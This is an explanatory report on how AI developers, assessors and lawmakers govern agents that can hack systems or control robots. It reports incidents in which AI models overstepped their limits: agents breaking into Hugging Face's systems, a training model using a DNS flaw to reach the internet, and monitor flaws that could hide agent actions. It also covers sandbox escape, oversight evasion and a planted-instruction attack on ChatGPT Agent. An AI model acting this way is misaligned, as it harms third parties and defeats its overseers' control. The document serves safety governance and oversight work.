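# Deciding whether to give AI agents offensive hacking abilities or control of robots

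## What it means to give an AI agent hacking or robotic powers

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, software or machines. Given a goal, it runs a program or opens a web page, reads the result and picks the next action. It repeats this until it finishes, fails or someone stops it, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. The model chooses the actions, and the people who set it up normally supply the rest, including the software that carries out each action and any passwords or motors the agent can use.

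Most agents write code, search the web or fill in forms. Developers now also have to decide whether an agent may break into computer systems or move a machine in the same room as people. These questions come from separate fields, computer security and robot safety, but developers answer both by making the same few choices.

### Hacking and robot control in plain terms

Hacking usually starts from a flaw in software. An exploit is a working method of using such a flaw to make a system do something its owner does not allow. For example, an exploit might be a file that takes over the computer of whoever opens it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no repair exists when the attack comes. A hardened target is a system with strong, maintained security protections. A modern web browser, for example, runs web pages inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. An attacker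 who gains control of a page still has to break out of the sandbox, which tends to take several flaws chained together.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can chain software flaws into a full attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them. The resulting attack began when the browser opened an HTML file, then escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into root, the account that controls everything. These are OpenAI's own results, and it did not name the browser or the operating system.

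The robotic counterpart is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. If someone tells a robot to put a cup on a shelf, the model uses the instruction and the current camera image to produce a short stretch of joint movement, then uses a new image to correct it. One current example is *Gemini Robotics 2.5* from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The company says the model can control any type of robot, from tabletop machines to full humanoids, work hands with 22 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), and keep a humanoid balanced while it steps, squats and bends through cluttered rooms. These claims come from a product description without test results, which shows what Google DeepMind offers but very little about how safely a robot behaves under the model's control.

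### Four separate decisions

"Giving an agent hacking powers" can mean at least four things, and public argument tends to run them together.

A developer can train either skill into a model. Hacking skill is partly a by-product of other training, since a model that learns to read code and find bugs has learned much of what an attacker needs. Robot control usually requires movement data that the developer has to collect, so a model is less likely to gain that skill without the developer noticing.

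A developer can also remove the refusals that keep a model from using a skill it already has. Companies train their models to decline dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. Loosening these safeguards makes the skill available without changing it. OpenAI tested Astra on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its refusals, and reported that it refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the exploit-writing scores OpenAI published for Astra come from the version available under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work. The default version is more restricted, so someone has to decide who gets access to each.

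Connecting the agent to tools or hardware is a further step. For hacking, the connection might be a command line, an open network or login details. For a robot, it is the body and the speed and force that the engineers allow.

The last factor is who will use the agent or be exposed to it. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced security work to a small group of testers and only later to Daybreak Blue, while the general release went ahead with tighter limits. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly counts the scope of a deployment among the things that determine its risk, since a small, private release may pose substantially less risk than a public one. For robots, the scope has to include people who never agreed to be involved, such as a visitor who walks past the machine.

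An incident in July 2026 shows what goes wrong when one of these decisions is treated as a substitute for the others. Agents built on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which it was testing internally with reduced refusals of cyber tasks. No outside customer was involved, but the models' hacking skill, reduced refusals and connection to outside systems were enough to make the break-in possible.

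OpenAI now separates two ways a model like Astra could cause serious harm. Malicious people may use it, or the model may take unauthorised actions without any malicious person involved. Restricting who gets access helps with the first risk but does almost nothing about the second. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore sets different protections for different stages. It calls for isolation during research, alignment tests (which check whether the model does what its developers intend) and close monitoring when staff use the model, and protection against both misuse and misalignment when the public uses it.

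### Capability and affordance

Capability is the skill of the model itself. An affordance is something an agent can reach or do through its tools, permissions or hardware. The same model can be close to harmless or very dangerous depending on its affordances.

The effects of an AI model's skills depend on the tools and access it is given. If Astra finds a flaw in a copy of a browser on an isolated computer, its operators can report it to the browser's maker. On an open network with stolen login details, the model can use the same skill to break into systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". Similarly, if Gemini Robotics 2.5 misjudges a movement while controlling a simulated body, it does no damage. The same error can break a cup if the model controls a light tabletop arm, and may break a nurse's wrist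 if it controls a humanoid standing nearby.

Removing a model's tools or robot body is close to a complete safeguard for robot control, but only a partial one for hacking. A vision-language-action model can still produce movement commands without a body, but they have no physical effect. A hacking model without tools can still write an exploit as text, which a person can copy and run, so hacking safeguards have to rely more on refusals and limits on users.

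A second, more troubling asymmetry is that hacking skill can give an agent powers nobody granted it. A robot's body limits what it can do, but an agent that can exploit security flaws may be able to escape its sandbox, obtain credentials and reach machines its developers never connected it to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers this risk at two levels of severity. A model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring might undermine the company's ability to control every other risk, and the highest level includes hacking military or industrial systems. Some of those systems move heavy equipment, so a developer who grants hacking ability but withholds robots has not entirely ruled out the agent gaining physical control.

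When Google DeepMind looks for risks, it separates a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances. It lists "limiting affordances" as a possible safeguard against misaligned models. Its sample measures against misuse by people are mainly things like user verification, account moderation and jailbreak detection.

### The documents that govern the choice

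A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tracks and what it must do when a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares these policies and lists features they share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and an intention to test in ways that do not underestimate the model's abilities. Most of the policies' requirements depend on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt development.

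OpenAI uses version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, which tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In August 2026 the company announced that it was revising the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September it still judged Astra by the existing thresholds. A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets legal duties in California and the European Union.

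Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is at version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the policy a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. A February 2026 rewrite of the policy added published safety roadmaps and reports that quantify risk across all the company's deployed models. Google DeepMind's framework is at version 3.1, published April 17, 2026. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for AI research and misalignment.

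The OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents treat hacking as a separate category, but neither has a category for control of robots. The closest is a clause in OpenAI's biological threshold about a model that someone can connect "to tools and equipment" to make a biological threat without human help. That clause covers equipment only as a means of making the threat.

### How the two powers compare

Harm from hacking spreads at network speed. An exploit can work against any machine that runs the same flawed software, wherever the attacker is. A robot can harm only what its body can touch, but within that range it leaves less time to intervene. OpenAI runs Astra with monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop suspicious activity. This makes sense against an intrusion that needs many steps, but a monitor that takes even a second or two is too slow to stop a robot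 arm already swinging toward someone's head.

Hacking agents are easier to multiply than robots. Anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand hacking agents at once, and OpenAI gives this kind of scaling as a reason to track the skill, since automated attacks in volume might upset the present balance between attackers and defenders. A thousand robots need a thousand bodies, with enough factories, buyers and floor space for them all. This limit offers less protection than it seems to, because many robots can run the same model. A faulty update could put the same mistake into every machine in a fleet at the same time, and if the model is sold for robots of all shapes, the fault could reach several product lines.

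Whether anyone can undo the damage depends on what the agent did. An administrator can often restore a wiped server from a backup and close the hole, but nobody can recall stolen medical records or a stolen copy of an AI model. Google DeepMind points out that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, may be able to remove its safeguards. If a robot dents a shelf, the owner can pay to repair it, but a crushed hand may be permanent. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from misaligned models inside the company. Stopping an agent is also less simple when it controls a robot. Revoking a hacking agent's access does no harm in itself, but a humanoid robot that balances actively may fall on someone when it loses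 power.

Most victims of hacking had no part in the decision to give an agent that ability. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and the customers of any company that an agent breaks into will never have heard of the agent. A robot hurts the people around it, who can at least see it and whose employer has usually agreed to have it there. The scale of harm also differs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its legal document uses a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. One robot in one workplace will hardly ever reach either bar. It would probably also fail OpenAI's requirement that a tracked harm be new, since industrial robots could injure workers long before today's models existed. This may explain why robot control is missing from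 the framework's list. The closest wording is in the legal document, which counts autonomous conduct that would be murder or assault if a person did it as a form of loss of control. It is doubtful that a robot's accident would qualify, because both crimes normally depend on the state of mind behind the act.

Both skills can also protect people, but hacking is the harder case. When OpenAI tested Astra on recent browser flaws, it discovered and used two zero-days, which the company then began reporting to the software's maintainers. Defenders and attackers do the same work until they discover a flaw, so a refusal that stops an attacker at an early step also stops a defender. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its limits on Astra will block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to close holes in their own systems.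 The harm could be large if attackers get comparable tools elsewhere.

Robots can protect people by taking over dangerous work, such as entering a burning building or handling toxic waste. Google DeepMind gives no figures for injuries avoided, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the good and bad uses are easier to separate. An operator can let a robot into a contaminated hall and keep it out of the canteen, or limit its force whenever a person is near. This separation fails in rescue work, because the robot has to grip a person hard enough to lift them.

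## Who must approve the decision, and what triggers a review

The company that builds a model also approves its release. Neither California nor the European Union requires a developer to get permission before giving an agent hacking abilities, so the checks before release are mostly internal. Companies differ in who must review a model and whether those reviewers can refuse approval. They differ even more in what changes trigger another review. This difference is important when a company adds a new tool to a model it approved months ago.

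### OpenAI's path to approval

At OpenAI, every covered model goes through automated tests before release. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as probing by human experts or an outside evaluator. In deciding, the group considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores.

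If the model has crossed a threshold, the group needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in the proposed release and matches each to a safeguard. It gives evidence of how well the safeguards work and estimates the risk that remains with them in place. For a hacking agent, one entry might cover a criminal who gets around the model's refusals, and another might cover an agent that breaks out of its sandbox on its own. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose different terms. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible, which favours narrowing a release (to fewer users, say) over stopping it.

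The group can only advise. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf. Leadership may decide without the group's participation, and the framework explicitly denies the group the power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members and the chair to renewable one-year terms, so advisers who argue against a profitable launch can be reappointed only by the people who wanted it.

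OpenAI's leadership does sometimes choose to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until smaller runs gave it more evidence about how the model behaves. But leadership can also end a pause it has chosen.

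Only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review a decision, and the board can then reverse it or order a different course. But a release does not have to wait for a board vote, so the directors must learn of a problem early enough to act. Timing matters more for models that can hack than for most products, because withdrawing a model after a week does not remove the exploits people have already written with it.

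Any employee, including those outside the approval chain, can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material, and can report a suspected breach of the framework.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

On paper, Google DeepMind's reviewers have more power than OpenAI's because they approve releases rather than only recommend them. Once a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's capability levels, the company allows its external release only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. If the model has reached a critical level, the reviewers must also have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

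The framework refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but it does not identify the reviewers by name or job title, or include a rule for resolving disagreements. The governance function could be an independent committee or the same executives who want to launch the product. OpenAI's arrangement gives its safety group less power, but outsiders can tell who is responsible for the decision.

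Google DeepMind's governance function can also exempt low-risk external releases, such as access for a small number of trusted testers, from the usual capability assessment. This is a sensible way to avoid months of paperwork for a small test. But a company is also likely to introduce a hacking agent by giving a few trusted users early access, so the exemption can apply when the company knows least about the model.

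Another gap is that when a model reaches the critical level for cyber attack, Google DeepMind requires approval of the remaining misuse risk for external release, but not for internal use or further development. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough protection against insiders who might misuse the model. But the Hugging Face break-in involved only OpenAI's own models in an internal test, with no malicious insider. Google DeepMind covers that kind of danger separately. Once a model is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control, it periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk internal use. A model that hacks well but is poor at evading oversight could still reach Google's engineers without that assessment, unless it had also reached one of the levels for automating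 AI research.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to release a model. Before releasing it, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board's members. Two people therefore shared the decision, compared with one at OpenAI, although the Responsible Scaling Officer worked for the chief executive. In February 2026, Anthropic added company-wide risk reports. These don't depend on the launch of a new model, so they are a natural place to notice that an existing model has gained a new ability.

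### When an old model gets a new tool

Suppose a developer approves a model in spring, then in autumn gives it a login to a hospital's network or connects it to a robot arm. The model can now affect things it couldn't reach when it was approved, but its score on a test of skill may be the same because its weights have not changed.

OpenAI's rules cover this case, at least for tools. OpenAI requires a review of any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless a Safeguards Report already covers the risk. Most of its examples concern new or improved models, but one is a significant change to the deployment of an existing model, such as a major new feature or letting customers retrain it, if the change makes the old reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Another is an agent that substantially advances what AI systems can do, even if only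 OpenAI's staff will use it. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the rules apply.

That last provision has a weakness, because the group can settle only the unclear cases that someone brings to it. A product team may see a new permission as an ordinary software update, and an agent can collect many such permissions, none of which looks significant on its own.

Google DeepMind's trigger is narrower. After the first release, a later version of a model needs a full new assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or much better performance, and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A new tool on an unchanged model does not clearly meet the first condition. The company tries to make up for this by testing models with the kind of software people will probably build around them. This works for tools the testers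 expect, but for a tool someone invents a year later, the company relies mainly on monitoring after release.

European rules add another trigger. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to sending EU authorities an updated report if new uses of a model, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increase the risk. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip this periodic update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if a more capable model is less than a month away. An old model with a dangerous new connection could go without a periodic update because its capabilities have not changed, so catching the added risk depends largely on someone noticing the integration.

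On September 29, 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra had begun, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card, the public document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. The appendix covers always-on agents, which OpenAI calls "dots" and which keep running when an ordinary agent would finish its task and stop. Launching them changes how long the model acts and how often a person looks at what it is doing, even if the model itself stays the same.

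That change affects the argument for safety under OpenAI's own framework. A Safeguards Report can rely on the claim that a misaligned model cannot do harm because it lacks the necessary access or cannot persist for long enough. The framework lists limits on persistence as a safeguard that supports this claim. A developer that launches an always-on agent removes much of that support and has to replace it with something else, such as closer monitoring or tighter permissions. OpenAI also says that a model needs a separate Safeguards Report on misalignment if it has reached a high level in hacking or another tracked area and can carry out long attacks without human direction.

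OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives direct evidence that persistence matters. Staff making limited use of a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, because a series of steps can be harmful even when no single step looks wrong. Then it restored limited access. The model's behaviour in use triggered this review. A developer who assumed that good results on short tasks would carry over to an always-on agent would be repeating the mistake.

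The appendix on dots shows that OpenAI considered a new way of running an old model worth documenting publicly, which is better than waiting for the next model. But disclosure gives outsiders no power over the approval.

Connecting a model to a robot might not trigger a review. If OpenAI connected Astra to a humanoid robot, this would surely count as a significant new feature, but the framework would require a review only if the robot had a plausible chance of taking the model past a threshold in one of the three tracked areas. The ability to break someone's arm would not take it past any of them. Google DeepMind's process has a similar gap. Its staff look at a model's modality (the kinds of input and output it handles) when they check for changes, so they might well notice that a model had started to produce movement commands, but they would have no capability level for injuries from a machine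 to assess it against. Under the frontier frameworks, the robot would be subject only to product-safety rules and whatever separate checks the company makes.

### Reviews before and during training

A review just before release comes too late if the model can do damage while still in the laboratory. OpenAI's post of November 18, 2026 divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and matches each stage to its own main protection, described in the previous section. Each move to the next stage gives the agent more reach.

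During research, the main protection is isolation. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of the post by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after the Hugging Face incident so that environments for training frontier models have no live internet connection. The models run inside several layers of sandboxes, virtual machines and network boundaries. But isolation can still fail, as it did on September 20, when a model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a stop control that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

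A model has to be less isolated once employees start using it for their work. IT之家 reports that staff can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring for behavior such as attempts to get round security limits or send sensitive data outside. The move from research to internal use therefore greatly expands what a model can do. For a hacking agent, this move may be more dangerous than the later public release, because a customer's agent does not normally have access to the code and systems that run the model. External deployment adds a huge number of strangers, some of them malicious, so OpenAI also has to protect against misuse.

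Safety cases are meant to bring a formal argument into the earlier stages. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. They matter because a long list of tests can fail to show whether a system is safe enough to deploy. If the claim is that a hacking agent cannot leave its test network, the developer has to explain what would stop it, produce evidence that the barrier works, and say what would prove the claim wrong. An engineer who knows about a weak DNS configuration can then challenge that specific claim.

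In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI says it believes structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

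That admission is fair, and it limits how much anyone can rely on a safety case. Engineers who certify an aircraft wing have decades of data about metal and air, while a developer who argues that a new model will not try to escape its sandbox is making a prediction about behaviour that may never have appeared before. Still, OpenAI says the process will slow its releases, according to IT之家, which suggests that it involves more than rewriting existing test reports. Google DeepMind's requirement is firmer, since a model at a critical level needs a safety case before external release, but it generally applies later, after the model has been trained.

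OpenAI has since proposed a trigger that every developer would share. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on November 30 the company called for industry-wide limits that a developer could cross only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Developers would find it hard to avoid such a measure by renaming a model or calling it a minor update. But giving a model a password or a robot doesn't change its perplexity, so the proposal would do little to catch the changes that current triggers are most likely to miss.

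### What outside assessors may see

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it calls embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may receive, depending on the task: model versions saved at different points in training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and conversations with the researchers responsible.

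Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal any attempt. These claims are directly relevant to hacking agents, since an agent that can break into a stranger's server may also be able to break the monitors watching it.

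The other three have narrower tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, and will use samples of the model's work and records from OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, using its expertise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Thezvi compared this arrangement to contract work because Goodfire's main audience is those researchers.

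Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. If an engineer sees a hacking agent do something alarming and their manager would rather not discuss it, the engineer is unlikely to speak up under those terms.

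Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual researchers and sets different terms for each group. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so its tone calls for caution, but OpenAI concedes that METR's task is smaller than METR had proposed. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back.

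OpenAI responds that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list and request a formal statement from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

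An earlier trial gives both sides some support. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher into OpenAI between July 21 and August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get round security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The public got a broad summary of a 61-page report, and the researchers could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed.

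Apollo's publication terms are better, because OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unflattering, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. But it may matter more that Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. That would help readers by showing that something is missing, though they would not learn what it is.

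The most serious omission concerns the approval path. As thezvi notes, none of the four groups is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo may discover that a monitor is weak without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group knew this when it recommended a release. The four groups also can't block that release. They can publish, subject to their terms, and leave it to leadership, the board or the public to act. OpenAI's leaders still have a reason to listen, because a warning is harder to ignore when it will soon be published.

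### What governments can test

Government testers have found similar flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2025 the US center found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent through planted instructions. The resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites.

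The centre tested the agent with its tools attached, and testing the model alone could not have found these holes. It used its early access to learn how the system worked, but did its later attack testing on the version already released to the public. Its work made the product safer, but it did not decide whether OpenAI could launch it.

The US testing framework of August 2026 is also voluntary, so a company can decline a test or go ahead after a bad result, although it might find that hard to explain if something later went wrong. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI gave as one reason for bringing in the embedded assessors, likewise depends on companies keeping their word.

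OpenAI now argues for more than this. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out the company's support for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do, and for state laws until Congress acts. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. The most important detail is whether such an institution could refuse a release. An agency that can only test models would find more weaknesses like those in ChatGPT Agent. If it could also refuse a release, it would be the first body outside the company with a say in the decision to launch.

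### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which makes the framework legally binding. The state does not approve models in advance, but developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A new tool on an unchanged model does not obviously count as a modified version, so the law may have the same weakness as the company frameworks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

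California can go to court afterwards. ITPro reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident just one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth and fast development ahead of safety. The case may influence how OpenAI runs its next internal test of a hacking agent.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they do not need the state's permission to release a model.

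EU law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale cyber attack and loss of control. OpenAI records its assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report, along with its justification for accepting the risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. For a hacking agent, one such condition could be a new connection to outside networks. OpenAI Ireland Limited is legally responsible in Europe, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. This gives a second board a formal interest in the decision, even though the engineers and the chief executive are in California.

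Unlike the two American states, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not license models before launch, so a company can still release a model before answering the Commission's questions. Its power also ends at the EU's borders, although an exploit written outside the EU works just as well on computers inside it.

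## Where lab frameworks set the threshold for hacking ability

The laws leave developers to decide how good at hacking a model must be before special precautions apply, and each company usually defines that threshold in a sentence or two about what the model can do. The wording can determine whether a company may sell a model or even keep training it. OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking and Google DeepMind has one.

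| Level | What the model can do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Examples are automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". | Protect the model from theft. Have safeguards against misuse before outside release, and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use by staff. |
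| OpenAI: Critical | Either: with tools, it produces "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", and does so "without human intervention". Or: it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when given "only a high level desired goal". | Have safeguards during development as well as before release. Halt further development until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be enough. |
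| Google DeepMind: Cyber uplift level 1 | It gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale". | Protect the model's weights to a recommended standard. Before outside release, make a safety case and approve the remaining risk. |

### OpenAI's two levels

The bottleneck in OpenAI's High level is mostly skilled labour, which now limits the number of attacks. A gang with three good hackers can break into only so many companies in a month. If a model can do their work from start to finish, the gang can attack as many companies as it can afford to run the model against. High therefore covers an increase in existing kinds of attack, while Critical covers attacks without a ready precedent.

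The High and Critical levels both involve zero-day exploits, which blurs the border between them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, from December 2025, describes High partly as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits. To reach Critical, a model must do this across many critical systems and without human involvement. By that December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach High. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice hacking puzzles, had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

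OpenAI's High threshold mainly sets conditions for releasing a model, but two of its requirements apply earlier. OpenAI must secure the model during development, and must guard against misaligned behaviour before its own staff use the model on a large scale. OpenAI doesn't say how many staff or agents would make internal use "large-scale". An internal test like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in might not count as deployment.

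The rule for Critical is much stricter and requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework doesn't specify these safeguards, so the company had to work them out when Astra approached the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. OpenAI treated this doubt as enough reason to restrict the model's network and tool access, strengthen the encryption of its weights, and begin monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also paused any Astra work that did not meet the new controls.

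Eleven days later OpenAI explained that when its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Some Astra training continued throughout because it met the new requirements. Whether OpenAI obeyed its own instruction to halt depends on whether the August controls count as the missing specification. OpenAI can fairly argue that they do, since it described them publicly and stopped the work that did not comply. But it wrote them after learning what Astra could probably do, when each week of delay was already expensive, so it had a strong incentive to conclude that controls it could build quickly were sufficient.

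OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, uses almost the same wording for the upper two of its three cyber tiers. The lowest tier covers models that are no more useful than public resources or that help with known methods of attack. For the middle tier, OpenAI adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". When a model reaches a tier, OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The instruction to halt development comes from the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, so California may find that instruction harder to enforce.

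### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on uplift, the extra ability a model gives people compared with a world without generative AI. A model that makes a skilled hacker five times faster but needs her advice at every step could reach that threshold if the added harm were large enough. It would not meet the zero-day condition for OpenAI's Critical level, because a person is involved throughout.

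Google DeepMind's cyber level covers misuse by people. An agent that attacks systems on its own initiative falls mainly under a separate level for stealth and situational awareness.

The company also sets an alert threshold slightly below the cyber level. When a model crosses it, staff assess how close the model is to the cyber level and draw up a response plan. If they find that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too sensitive, but it means that crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee new safeguards.

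Google DeepMind recommends Security level 2+ for a model at the cyber level. This level starts from a standard by RAND, an American research organisation, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google DeepMind accepts that governments might want to steal such a model, but argues that stronger security would probably slow innovation too much, because defenders can automate their work and adapt after a theft. That argument is plausible for web browsers, which update themselves within days, but much less so for a hospital scanner that nobody has updated in years.

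If a model at the level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with governments.

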